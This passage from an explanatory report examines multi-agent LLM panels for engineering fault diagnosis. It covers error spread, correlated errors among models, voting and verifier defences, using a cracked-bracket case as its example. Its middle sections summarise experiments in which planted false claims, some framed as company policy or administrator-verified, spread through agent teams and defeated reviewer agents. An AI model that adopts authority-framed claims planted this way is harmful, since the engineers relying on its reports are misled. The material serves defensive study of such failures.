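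The larger figures also did little to explain which teams succeeded. In the fitted equation, error amplification had no significant effect by itself. It had one only in combination with the single agent's success rate, and that effect was no longer significant after correcting for testing 19 terms at once. Each arrangement had the same amplification value for all six benchmarks, so it is difficult to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the arrangements.

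The software only joined the independent agents' answers, without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results are therefore no evidence against a system like Patera and Abeyaratne's, in which a comparer looks for errors in several separate solutions.

### Debate or a simple vote

The least computationally intensive way to combine several answers to the same question is to pick the most common one. This is called self-consistency when the answers all come from repeated runs of one model. Debate takes more computation because each agent has to read the others' answers and respond, often over several rounds. It improves on the original answers only if more of them change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

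There is little sign that a panel of specialists reliably does better than one general model. Smit and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that debate does not consistently outperform self-consistency and that the outcome depends heavily on the task and the settings. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, debating agents succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time and a single agent 46.6 per cent, but the debating agents took more than three times as many turns.

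*EnterpriseBench* tests adversarial debate and cooperative discussion, but not simple voting. In simulated consulting interviews, a single agent that reasoned step by step scored higher than either, with both models for which Yang and colleagues report full results. In a game about managing a retailer's stock, discussion produced the lowest costs of nine methods with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. These comparisons are rough because the methods had different computing budgets, but such a large change between models makes discussion hard to recommend in general.

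Voting works for a calculated stress but not for most written diagnoses. Two diagnoses of a cracked bracket may agree on fatigue, differ on what caused the load and recommend the same repair. A debate might at least reveal the disagreement about the load. For a calculation, it seems sensible to start with separate runs, count how many answers agree, and use discussion only when they differ.

### Engineering problems that suit a panel

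None of the six benchmarks in the scaling study involves physical engineering, so any advice for engineers has to be inferred from other kinds of work. The study's models date from 2025, and newer models succeed more often on their own, which may leave less for a team to add. The agents in each team also had the same tools and differed mainly in their instructions, so the study did not test a panel in which one agent has a structural solver and another has a fatigue database.

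Panels are most promising for problems in which several bodies of evidence need separate examination. To find out why the bracket cracked, for example, one agent can study photographs of the fracture surface, another can calculate the bracket's natural frequency, and a third can search the motor controller's records for hard starts. None has to wait for the others, and an engineer can check each result. The early stages of a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on a large machine also divide well, because each agent can take a different component and list the ways it could fail. Someone still has to look for failures that involve several components, since dividing the work by component tends to hide them.

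Redesigning the bracket is less suitable for a panel. A thicker plate changes the stress, the weight and the natural frequency, and each of these may require another change to the thickness. If three agents each handle one of them, they have to exchange results after every change, and any of them may use an old thickness. One agent with access to all the calculations can track the whole design. The same applies to most long calculations in which each step needs the previous result.

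A panel also adds little when the question is routine and one agent usually answers it correctly, or when a needed measurement is missing. If nobody knows how strongly the skid shakes, measuring it with an accelerometer will help more than adding a fourth specialist.

A firm can compare the panel with a single agent on the closed cases it uses to check the selection of specialists. Both should have the same documents, tools and amount of computing, and engineers should judge the answers without knowing which system wrote them. If the single agent finds the cause just as often, the firm can keep the tools and drop the panel.

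## How does one agent's error reach the final recommendation?

Because of error spread, one agent's mistake can reach the final report even if every later agent does its own calculation correctly.

### A false premise in the bracket case

Suppose the mistaken premise is "the load is static", meaning that the bracket carries only the steady weight of the electronics box. In fact, the skid jolts each time the pump starts, and the box then pulls on the bracket much harder than its weight alone would.

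The premise that the load is static appears when the coordinator writes a short brief for each agent. The engineer writes in the report that "The pump starts often", and the coordinator passes this on to the materials agent. The structures agent's brief has space only for dimensions, material and load. Under "load" the coordinator writes "weight of box, static", which omits the frequent starts. Every summary leaves something out, and at this stage nobody knows which sentence the diagnosis will depend on.

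The structures agent reuses the claim as a premise. It calculates the bending stress from the weight of the box and reports that a 5 mm plate would lower the stress by 36 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, because for a given load the stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, and (4/5)² is 0.64. However, the agent reports the result without the load it assumed. If the thicker plate resonated with the pump and the load rose by more than 56 per cent, the stress would be higher than before.

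An error can also spread when agents defer to one another. The materials agent has diagnosed fatigue, which requires a varying load, so it has evidence against the premise that the load is constant. It even remarks that the load probably changes when the pump starts. But it accepts the 5 mm plate from the structures agent's calculation, because loads are the structures agent's subject. The manufacturing agent also accepts the plate and confirms that the workshop can make it.

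Finally, the coordinator merges the contributions. It keeps the precise figure, which two agents accept, and drops the one remark that nobody answered. The engineer reads that all three agents support a 5 mm bracket with 36 per cent less stress, and cannot tell that the figure holds only for a static load.

### How errors add up over six steps

The panel took six steps: the brief, three analyses, the exchange of views and the merging. If each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, the probability that all six go right is

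0.95⁶ = 0.735

So about 26 reports in 100 would contain at least one error, although every step looks reliable by itself.

Like the calculation for missed specialists, this simple model assumes that errors are independent. The result would be better if errors tended to occur in the same reports. The model also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier one and that all errors are equally serious, though many would not change the advice. The 95 per cent figure is illustrative, not measured.

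Review changes the result. Suppose a reviewer checks each step, repairs a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Then

probability that a step ends up right = 0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × c

If a reviewer corrects half the errors and introduces none, the chance that each step is right rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent, and the chance that all six are right rises from 74 to 86 per cent. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 2 per cent of the correct steps, the chance that all six are right is only 76 per cent. Above about 2.6 per cent, the review introduces more errors than it corrects, because there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one.

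An error is probably harder to find if the only review comes at the end. In the bracket case, a reviewer who receives only the merged report never sees the sentence about the pump starting often. If a final review did catch half of the faulty reports, it would do as well, leaving 87 per cent correct.

### How a claim spreads between agents

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to one false claim as agents read one another's output. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or its conclusion depends on it. The structures agent's figure of 36 per cent meets the second condition, even though that agent's output never mentions a static load. An output that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count.

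Coverage is the average probability that an agent has adopted the claim, which in practice is the share of agents that have adopted it. The system reaches false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. The 17-fold figure in the scaling study estimates extra work, not coverage.

In the model, an agent that has adopted the claim has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. If an agent reads k others that have all adopted the claim, the probability that it adopts the claim in that round is

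1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for a group in which every agent reads every other agent. An agent that reads one other agent making a claim therefore has a 37 per cent chance of adopting it, and an agent that reads four has an 84 per cent chance. This increase can come from repetition alone, because all four may have taken the claim from the same source.

Agents can also drop the claim, with probability δ per round. The researchers derive a warning test from this, which is that a small error tends to grow when

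β × ρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds output back to its members. For five agents, it is 4 if every agent reads every other, and 2 if four agents exchange messages only with a coordinator. In a one-way chain it is 0, so the test can never predict growth, yet coverage reached 92 per cent in the researchers' own one-way chain. They describe the test as a heuristic, and it is no use for a panel that only passes work down a line.

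The values of β and δ also come from a very simple experiment, in which the researchers planted a random codeword and counted the agents that repeated it. The model closely matched the resulting curves but fitted records of false claims in real tasks less well. This is unsurprising, because copying a codeword is much simpler than accepting an engineering assumption.

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in six popular frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each team. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted it, and in the sixth an average of 89 per cent did. Agents with the role of reviewer or quality engineer did not reliably stop the spread.

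How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. A coordinator can therefore filter out much of what its workers get wrong, but no agent filters out the coordinator's own errors. The false premise about the bracket began in the coordinator's brief, where an error spreads furthest.

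The way a false claim is presented also affects how far it spreads. In another experiment, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages, which in most settings rarely affected the final product. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it corrupted at least 85 per cent of the final products in five frameworks and 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth. The error in the first experiment spread almost completely, probably in large part because it was placed in an agent's instructions. A load stated in the coordinator's brief has similar authority, because the structures agent has no reason to question it.

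Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. Errors corrected at step 2 had contaminated 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds for errors corrected at step 6. This increase follows almost by definition, since the measure counts the faulty work produced before the correction. It shows that a late correction leaves more work to redo, but not that it is more likely to fail.

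### How often later agents correct a mistake

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models make on their own. They split each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. For example, "The new bracket is thicker and will not crack" contains two claims. The software compares each claim with a list of reference facts, and a language model also judges whether the claim has support. The answer's hallucination score is the average over all its claims, from 0 for full support to 1 for none.

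The software follows a claim from one agent to the next by using embeddings to find the closest match in the next answer. This method may match a claim with its opposite, which matters for engineering. For example, "the load is static" and "the load is not static" may look like a close match because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

The researchers ran 500 chains on ten general subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, and each agent read all the earlier answers before writing its own. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. The table shows, in per cent, what happened to the claims at each handover.

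| Outcome | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| Weakened | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Preserved | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| Amplified | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Deleted | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| True claim made worse | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Later agents corrected about a third of the claims at each handover, while roughly half remained as errors in a weaker, equal or stronger form. Deleting a claim also lowers the score, because a deleted claim no longer counts as unsupported.

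Some of the improvement comes from the choice of models. In Jamshidi and colleagues' results, GPT-5.3's average score matches the first agents' average to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's matches the third agents'. GPT-5.3 must therefore have written first and Llama-3-70B third throughout, so the lower final score could mean only that Llama-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims. In separate runs with the order changed, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. Reading earlier answers seemed to help, but only a little over half as much as the main result suggests.

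The chains also lost correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents, whereas a single agent scored 0.792 and a model with retrieved documents scored 0.815. An answer with fewer unsupported statements is not much better for an engineer if the agents achieved this partly by leaving things out. They could easily drop a caution about how the load might vary.

In their set-up, Jamshidi and colleagues list chains of five and seven agents and runs with a deliberately injected error, but they give no results for either. The closest evidence is in a companion paper.

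### The effect of who reads whom

The companion paper, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), gave six agents 1,317 general-knowledge questions and let them read one another's answers over five rounds. With no planted error, the share of false claims stayed at about 0.6 per cent. When one agent introduced false claims in the first round, the share rose from 8.2 per cent in that round to 14.6 per cent in the fifth.

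False claims became more common as agents had more contact with each other. Without any defence, their share rose from 8.2 per cent after one round to 16.1 per cent after ten. Under attack, it rose from 9.4 per cent with three agents to 15.7 per cent with twelve. The share also varied with how the agents were connected, from 9.1 per cent in a ring, where agents read only their neighbours, to 12.6 per cent when everyone read everyone and 13.9 per cent in a network built around a few well-connected hubs.

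The directions of these effects are plausible, but the exact numbers are less reliable because the tables disagree. For instance, Jamshidi reports that planted errors grew by a factor of 1.28, while the round-by-round figures imply 1.78.

Errors shrink along the chains in one paper and grow in the other, but the two papers study different kinds of error. When a model makes a mistake about DNA, the next model has probably learned the correct fact from thousands of texts and can fix it. The false claims in the companion paper's attacks were deliberate. The claim "the load is static" was not deliberate, but it is also hard to correct, because no text a model learned from describes how this particular skid moves. An agent could recognise the mistake only from the engineer's report, the evidence of fatigue or a measurement.

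### Finding the step that caused the failure

When a recommendation is wrong, the developer needs to know what to fix. Pan, Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of such failures, from more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work. Xie and colleagues summarise MAST as 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions are recurring causes.

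The bracket failure arguably belongs in all three groups, because the coordinator's form had no space for how the load varies, no agent answered the materials agent's remark, and nobody checked the result against the original report. A developer who records only one of these faults may fix the wrong thing.

One way to assign responsibility is to correct a single step and see whether the outcome changes. A better brief would have prevented the error. So might a structures agent that asked where the load figure came from, or a materials agent that maintained its objection. If the coordinator had kept the remark in the report, the stress figure would still have been wrong, but the engineer would have had a warning. Repairing the earliest fault may not be the best fix, even though that fault is the natural one to blame, because summaries will always lose some detail. Changing how the panel treats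 unanswered remarks could be more useful.

Xie and colleagues propose a lineage graph, a record of where each claim first appeared and which later claims depend on it. Software can build one from the saved messages after a failure, but it has to recognise the same claim in different words. This is difficult when "weight of box, static" has become "36 per cent less stress" two steps later. The graph also records only what the agents wrote, and the bracket failure began with something the coordinator left out. It would need to include the engineer's original report to show that "The pump starts often" never reached the structures agent. The researchers' experiments tested whether the graph helps to contain errors, so it remains unclear how often it would identify the agent that introduced one.

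### What a verifier can catch

Xie and colleagues used their lineage graph as part of a defence that checks messages before other agents read them. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If any claim contradicts a confirmed one, the message is sent back for rewriting. Claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted are treated as uncertain. The fast version passes uncertain claims on with a label. The strict version first searches a knowledge base for evidence and uses a language model to judge them.

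The table compares this defence with agents that review their own work and with a guard that accepts or rejects whole messages. The figures are averages over three frameworks and three styles of false claim. A result is usable if it is complete and free of the planted error.

| Defence | Free of the planted error | Usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
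| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim checks, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The guard that checked whole messages kept most errors out but usually prevented the team from finishing the task. Checking individual claims worked much better because the agents could keep the sound parts of a message. Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. In one framework, the fast version kept out only 58 per cent of the claims presented as company policy.

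Blocking bad claims was essential. When the researchers let the software detect these claims but not block them, only 3 per cent of the results were free of the error, almost the same as with no defence. Marking a claim as doubtful evidently achieves little if the next agent can still use it.

These checks work when there is something to compare a claim with. A knowledge base might contain the strength of an aluminium alloy, but probably not how a particular pump skid moves. So the claim "the load is static" would remain uncertain, and even the strict version passes on claims it cannot settle, with a label.

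Jamshidi also found that outside verification was the most effective single measure, reducing the share of false claims from 11.8 to 8.9 per cent. The share fell to 7.2 per cent when verification was combined with two other measures, giving unreliable agents less influence and temporarily excluding the worst. However, these gains depend on a reliable verifier. When the experimenter reversed 30 per cent of the verifier's verdicts at random, the share with all three measures was 11.9 per cent, so the measures no longer helped. A verifier biased towards accepting false claims did more damage than a compromised agent.

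A panel's verifier should therefore check the work against the engineer's original report, as *EngiAgent*'s does, and not only against the other agents' summaries. In the bracket case, it could then notice that the engineer reported frequent starts but the calculation was based on a constant load. It would still miss the error if the engineer had never mentioned the starts.

### Keeping sources and doubts visible

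Provenance is a record of where a claim came from. The structures agent's load, for example, would be labelled "static, assumed by the coordinator, no measurement". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that current agent systems lack a reliable trail from a claim to its evidence. They warn that without one, a system can store an early error as an assumption and later wrongly treat it as confirmation.

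The record also shows when agents are repeating the same assumption. If three agents mention a static load and all three entries trace back to the same line in the brief, the panel has one assumption and no evidence for it. But a genuine source can still be wrong for the purpose. An accelerometer reading taken while the pump runs steadily would make "static" look well supported, although it doesn't measure the jolt at start-up. The record also helps only if someone reads it, and the blocking experiment suggests that software should stop any calculation that rests on an unsupported load until the engineer confirms the load.

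Preserved dissent means that the final report keeps every unanswered objection. The engineer would then see the materials agent's remark next to the 36 per cent figure. The case for this measure is theoretical, because the cascade studies don't test it. It prevents the coordinator from removing a doubt during merging. Like a debate graph, it can't supply a doubt that no agent raised, and the engineer may miss an important objection among 20 minor ones. A developer could reduce that problem by requiring agents to state which result each objection would change and which measurement would settle it.

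Separate first answers work earlier in the process. Each agent completes its analysis before reading the others, so the materials agent can't defer to a calculation it hasn't seen. In Xie and colleagues' model, this removes the links between the specialists for the first round but leaves the link from the coordinator, so a false statement in a shared brief would still reach every agent at once. Separate answers also don't prevent shared errors, which can arise without any contact between the agents.

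For this measure to work, every agent needs the engineer's original words as well as the brief, and should list its assumptions with its answer. The coordinator can then compare the lists before the discussion begins. In the bracket case, the materials agent would have listed "load varies" and the structures agent "load static". The panel could then have asked the engineer which was right before anyone recommended a thicker plate.

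## How much does agreement among the agents prove?

Agents can make the same error without communicating, so the engineer has to judge whether three agents' support for the 5 mm plate should count as three independent opinions or little more than one.

### Five independent judges

The best case for trusting agreement is Condorcet's jury theorem, which also underlies the system of repeated solvers. Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and an error by one has no bearing on whether the others are wrong. The probability that at least three are right is

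10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80 to 94 per cent. A unanimous answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because all five judges are right 32.8 per cent of the time and all five are wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that in 38.5 per cent of cases all five judges copy the same source, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and judge independently in the rest. Each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 89 per cent of the time. A unanimous answer is right only 87 per cent of the time, because one error in the shared source makes all five judges wrong.

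### Effective votes

Researchers measure how much a group of agents has in common by running them on cases with known answers and recording a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between two agents' records is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. The average correlation over all pairs of agents is called ρ (rho). If two agents are each wrong in 20 cases out of 100, they would both be wrong in about 4 cases if their errors were unrelated, and in about 10 with a ρ of 0.385, as in the example of the copied source.

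A formula from survey statistics converts ρ into an effective number of votes for n agents:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For five agents with a ρ of 0.385, this is 5 / 2.54, or about two votes. The table shows how this number changes as the panel grows.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.385 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.11 |

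The number levels off at 1/ρ because averaging cancels only the errors that the agents don't share. If each agent's error has a variance (average squared size) of 1, the average of n agents has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change ρ. The formula is exact for averaging numbers, such as five estimates of a load, but it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote.

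### What voting gained in practice

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two sets of questions, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third set, they chose the better of two explanations, which is a little closer to diagnosis. Each set had 1,000 questions, and the correct answer to each was the one most of 100 people had given.

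| | First sentence set | Second sentence set | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Effective votes, human panels | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

On the first set, ρ was 0.391, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote beat the average model by about 4.5 percentage points, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. But a user who had tested the models on known cases could have done as well or better with one of them.

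The human figures are less certain because Kohli estimated them by drawing ten answers per question from the pool of 100, without tracking individuals across questions. The comparison also favours the human panels. The answer key is the human majority, so a mistake most people made counts as correct.

Voting also improved accuracy only slightly on prediction-market questions, which ask whether a real event happened, such as a bill becoming law by a certain date. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave 1,189 of these questions to three models from different companies. The best model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4 per cent of the time. That difference is 12 questions, so it could be chance. If the models' errors had been independent, voting would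 have gained about nine percentage points. Instead, the error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how often a majority would still be wrong with an unlimited number of agents:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

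Here p is one agent's accuracy, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, which is usually higher than the correlation between their recorded errors. Li and Hai measured ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks that included code review and checking mathematical solutions. It averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. At that correlation, if each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, an infinitely large committee would still be wrong in about 14 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent.

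### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of agreement is agents sharing a base model. When Li and Hai ran one model repeatedly on the same cases, the median correlation between runs was 1.00, and taking a vote of three runs had almost no benefit.

Numerical estimates, which are closer to engineering than yes-or-no votes, gave a similar result. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 small and medium-sized open models for order-of-magnitude estimates on 529 questions. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. The random variations between a model's answers to a given question were statistically independent, but they were small compared with the model's bias on that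 question, which all 30 answers shared.

None of these experiments gave copies of a model different expert personas, so ρ for a typical panel of personas is unknown. It is probably high, given how little an expert title changes accuracy.

Models from different companies also share errors, presumably because they learned from similar text by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Some of this excess is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, the errors of accurate models overlapped more than those of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. Better models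 will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Agents may also agree because they read the same documents. Kota gave all three models the same ten web pages for each question. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned him, and all three models answered no. Their reasoning was sensible, and a fourth model given the same pages would probably have agreed.

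Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calculates how much extra readers of one document can add. Suppose several agents use the document to estimate a quantity. The document's own error has variance σ², and each agent's reading adds an error with variance ν². The correlation between the agents' reading errors is γ. However many agents read the document, the precision of their combined estimate (one divided by its variance) cannot exceed

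1 / (σ² + γν²)

In Bara's experiment, a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue, which averaged 500 units. The memos' typical error was about 50 units, the model's reading error was about 71, and γ was 0.72. With these values, one report has a typical error of 87 units, and averaging an unlimited number of reports on the same memo would still leave an error of 79.

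Meanwhile, the apparent certainty keeps growing as reports are added. Bara combined the reports as if they were independent and calculated ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. The ranges contained it 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports on one memo.

The agents also share a problem statement. If the coordinator wrongly describes the load as static in that statement, comparing the agents' answers won't reveal the error.

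### An engineering precedent

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence on human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the output that the majority produce. The idea comes from hardware, where a spare pump helps because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. A spare doesn't protect against a design fault, which is present in both pumps from the start.

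For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program, written independently from the same specification, and ran a million tests on each. According to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. For this program, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions' errors were independent at the 99 per cent confidence level.

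Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it, and pointed out that the study had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process that isolates the teams from one another and requires them to work differently. This may well reduce shared errors, but it is hard to prove that it removes them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for extremely reliable software, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

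A second version can still be worth having. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million runs. With a ρ of 0.385, they fail together about once in 2,600 runs. A system that does harm only when both fail is then 2.6 times safer than one program, whereas independent failures would make it 1,000 times safer.

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again. The agents on a panel may all be the same model, so they may be less independent than the 27 people who wrote the programs in the 1986 study.

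### Which remedies reduce shared error

Using different base models helps somewhat. In Li and Hai's data, it lowered the correlation from nearly 1 to about 0.6. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6 per cent lower than the average for teams of copies of each model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they examined was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Adding a weaker model for variety can make the answer worse.

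Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. A developer has to measure the correlation on cases like those the panel will handle.

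Giving the agents different evidence helps much more. When each of 16 reports in Bara's experiment came from its own memo, the ranges contained the true revenue 93 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when all 16 came from one memo. The memos' errors were independent by design, but real documents may share errors, as when two handbooks copy the same fatigue curve from an older one.

The wording of the reports does not show whether they rest on separate evidence. Bara grouped reports by similarity of wording, a common way to remove duplicates. Rewriting the explanations changed the number of groups a lot, while increasing the number of sources from one to four barely changed it. The panel therefore needs a record of where each agent's evidence came from to judge how much their agreement proves. If two agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time give the same answer to a yes-or-no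 question, that answer is 84 per cent likely to be right if they worked independently, but only 70 per cent if one copied the other.

Evidence for using different methods of calculation is weaker. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent a different template for breaking a question into parts. This reduced the team's error by 4.6 per cent, but the reduction was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several remedies. In another test, the models listed the factors to multiply and software did the multiplication. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52 to 67 per cent, because the models had chosen the wrong factors. These models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones might benefit more.

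An engineer can check a doubtful input only with a method that does not rely on it. A hand calculation and a computer simulation of the bracket will agree on the stress if both use the same static load. Comparing them can expose an error in the mesh or the arithmetic, but only a method that finds the load another way, such as a strain gauge on the bracket during a start, can expose an error in the load.

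### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, because it proves that at least one agent is wrong. On Kohli's first set, the majority was right on 91 per cent of the questions where all nine models agreed and 63 per cent of the others. In Kota's study, unanimous answers were right 88 per cent of the time and split ones 58 per cent.

Kota suggests accepting an answer automatically only when the models are unanimous and their average confidence is high. The models met both conditions on 47 per cent of the questions, and 98 per cent of those answers were right. When the models were unanimous but less confident, only 75 per cent of their answers were right. The rule might work for routine engineering questions, but the firm would have to test it on its own cases first.

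A unanimous vote can even be weaker evidence than a split one. In the example of the five judges who sometimes copy one source, a vote of four to one shows that they didn't copy, so the majority is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the vote is unanimous. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. The measured panels did not show this pattern overall, but an engineer should still be suspicious if a panel agrees immediately on a strange failure.

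The number of approvals to require also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Li and Hai found that choosing this number according to how serious it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a proposal reduced losses by 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Allowing for shared errors as well increased the reduction to 16 per cent. A two-to-one vote shouldn't be enough to approve a bracket whose failure could injure someone.

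Disagreement means less when the software requires an agent to object, or when two agents use different words for the same cause. Disagreement is most useful when the agents can trace it to a particular input, such as the load, because the engineer then knows what to measure.

### Why written diagnoses don't fit the voting model

The voting formulas assume that every agent answers the same question and is either right or wrong, but the specialists on an engineering panel answer different questions. The final page on the bracket lists three agents as supporters, but each finding comes from only one agent's work, and no agent has voted on whether the thicker plate will stop the cracking.

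A diagnosis can also be partly right, so the number of votes depends on whether the coordinator counts partial agreement as agreement.

In one respect, open questions make agreement more convincing. There are many possible causes of a cracked bracket, so two agents with unrelated errors would seldom name the same wrong one. Suppose two agents are each right half the time. They are then both right exactly as often as they are both wrong. If they name the same wrong cause in a fraction a of the cases where both are wrong, then

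probability that an agreed answer is right = 1 / (1 + a)

Kim, Garg and colleagues also studied 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options. If the models chose at random among the wrong options, *a* would be about 0.13 and an agreed answer would be right 89 per cent of the time. The measured average was 0.42, which lowers the figure to 70 per cent. Nobody knows *a* for real fault reports. It could be high, because "fatigue" is a plausible answer for almost any part that cracks after months of use.

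A firm could estimate ρ for its own panel by having every agent answer the same narrow question about each of its closed cases, such as whether vibration contributed to the failure. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 questions, which is more closed cases than many firms have. With fewer cases, it is safer to count several agents on one base model as a single opinion until separate evidence supports them.

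## How good are the causes and mitigations that these systems propose?

Researchers can also test a system's answers directly, by comparing them with causes that are already known or by asking engineers to judge them. For the cracked bracket, a full test would have to cover four qualities:

- **Whether the cause is right.** Fatigue is right, and a single static overload would be wrong.
- **Whether the list is complete.** A list with fatigue but without the jolts at start-up leaves out what drives the crack.
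- **Whether the mitigation would work.** A 5 mm plate might crack as well.
- **Whether it creates a new hazard.** A stiffer bracket might resonate with the pump and shake the electronics to pieces.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, and most published tests measure only the first.

### Finding a known cause

The largest tests of diagnosis come from software, where operators keep detailed records of what happened before a failure. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of records. The AI system being tested has to name the component that failed, when it failed and why. Its answer counts as correct only if all three are right.

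In January 2025 the best entry on the OpenRCA benchmark, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11.3 per cent of the cases right. LLM Stats, which tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 34.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the only model on its *OpenRCA* page. Newer models may do better, but Opus 4.6 still got about two in three cases wrong.

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues tested a two-agent system on the whole benchmark. One agent reasoned about the failure, and the other wrote and ran code to search the records. Depending on which of five models the system used, between 3.9 and 12.5 per cent of its diagnoses were fully right. It misread what the data meant in 71 per cent of the 1,675 runs, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 40 per cent.

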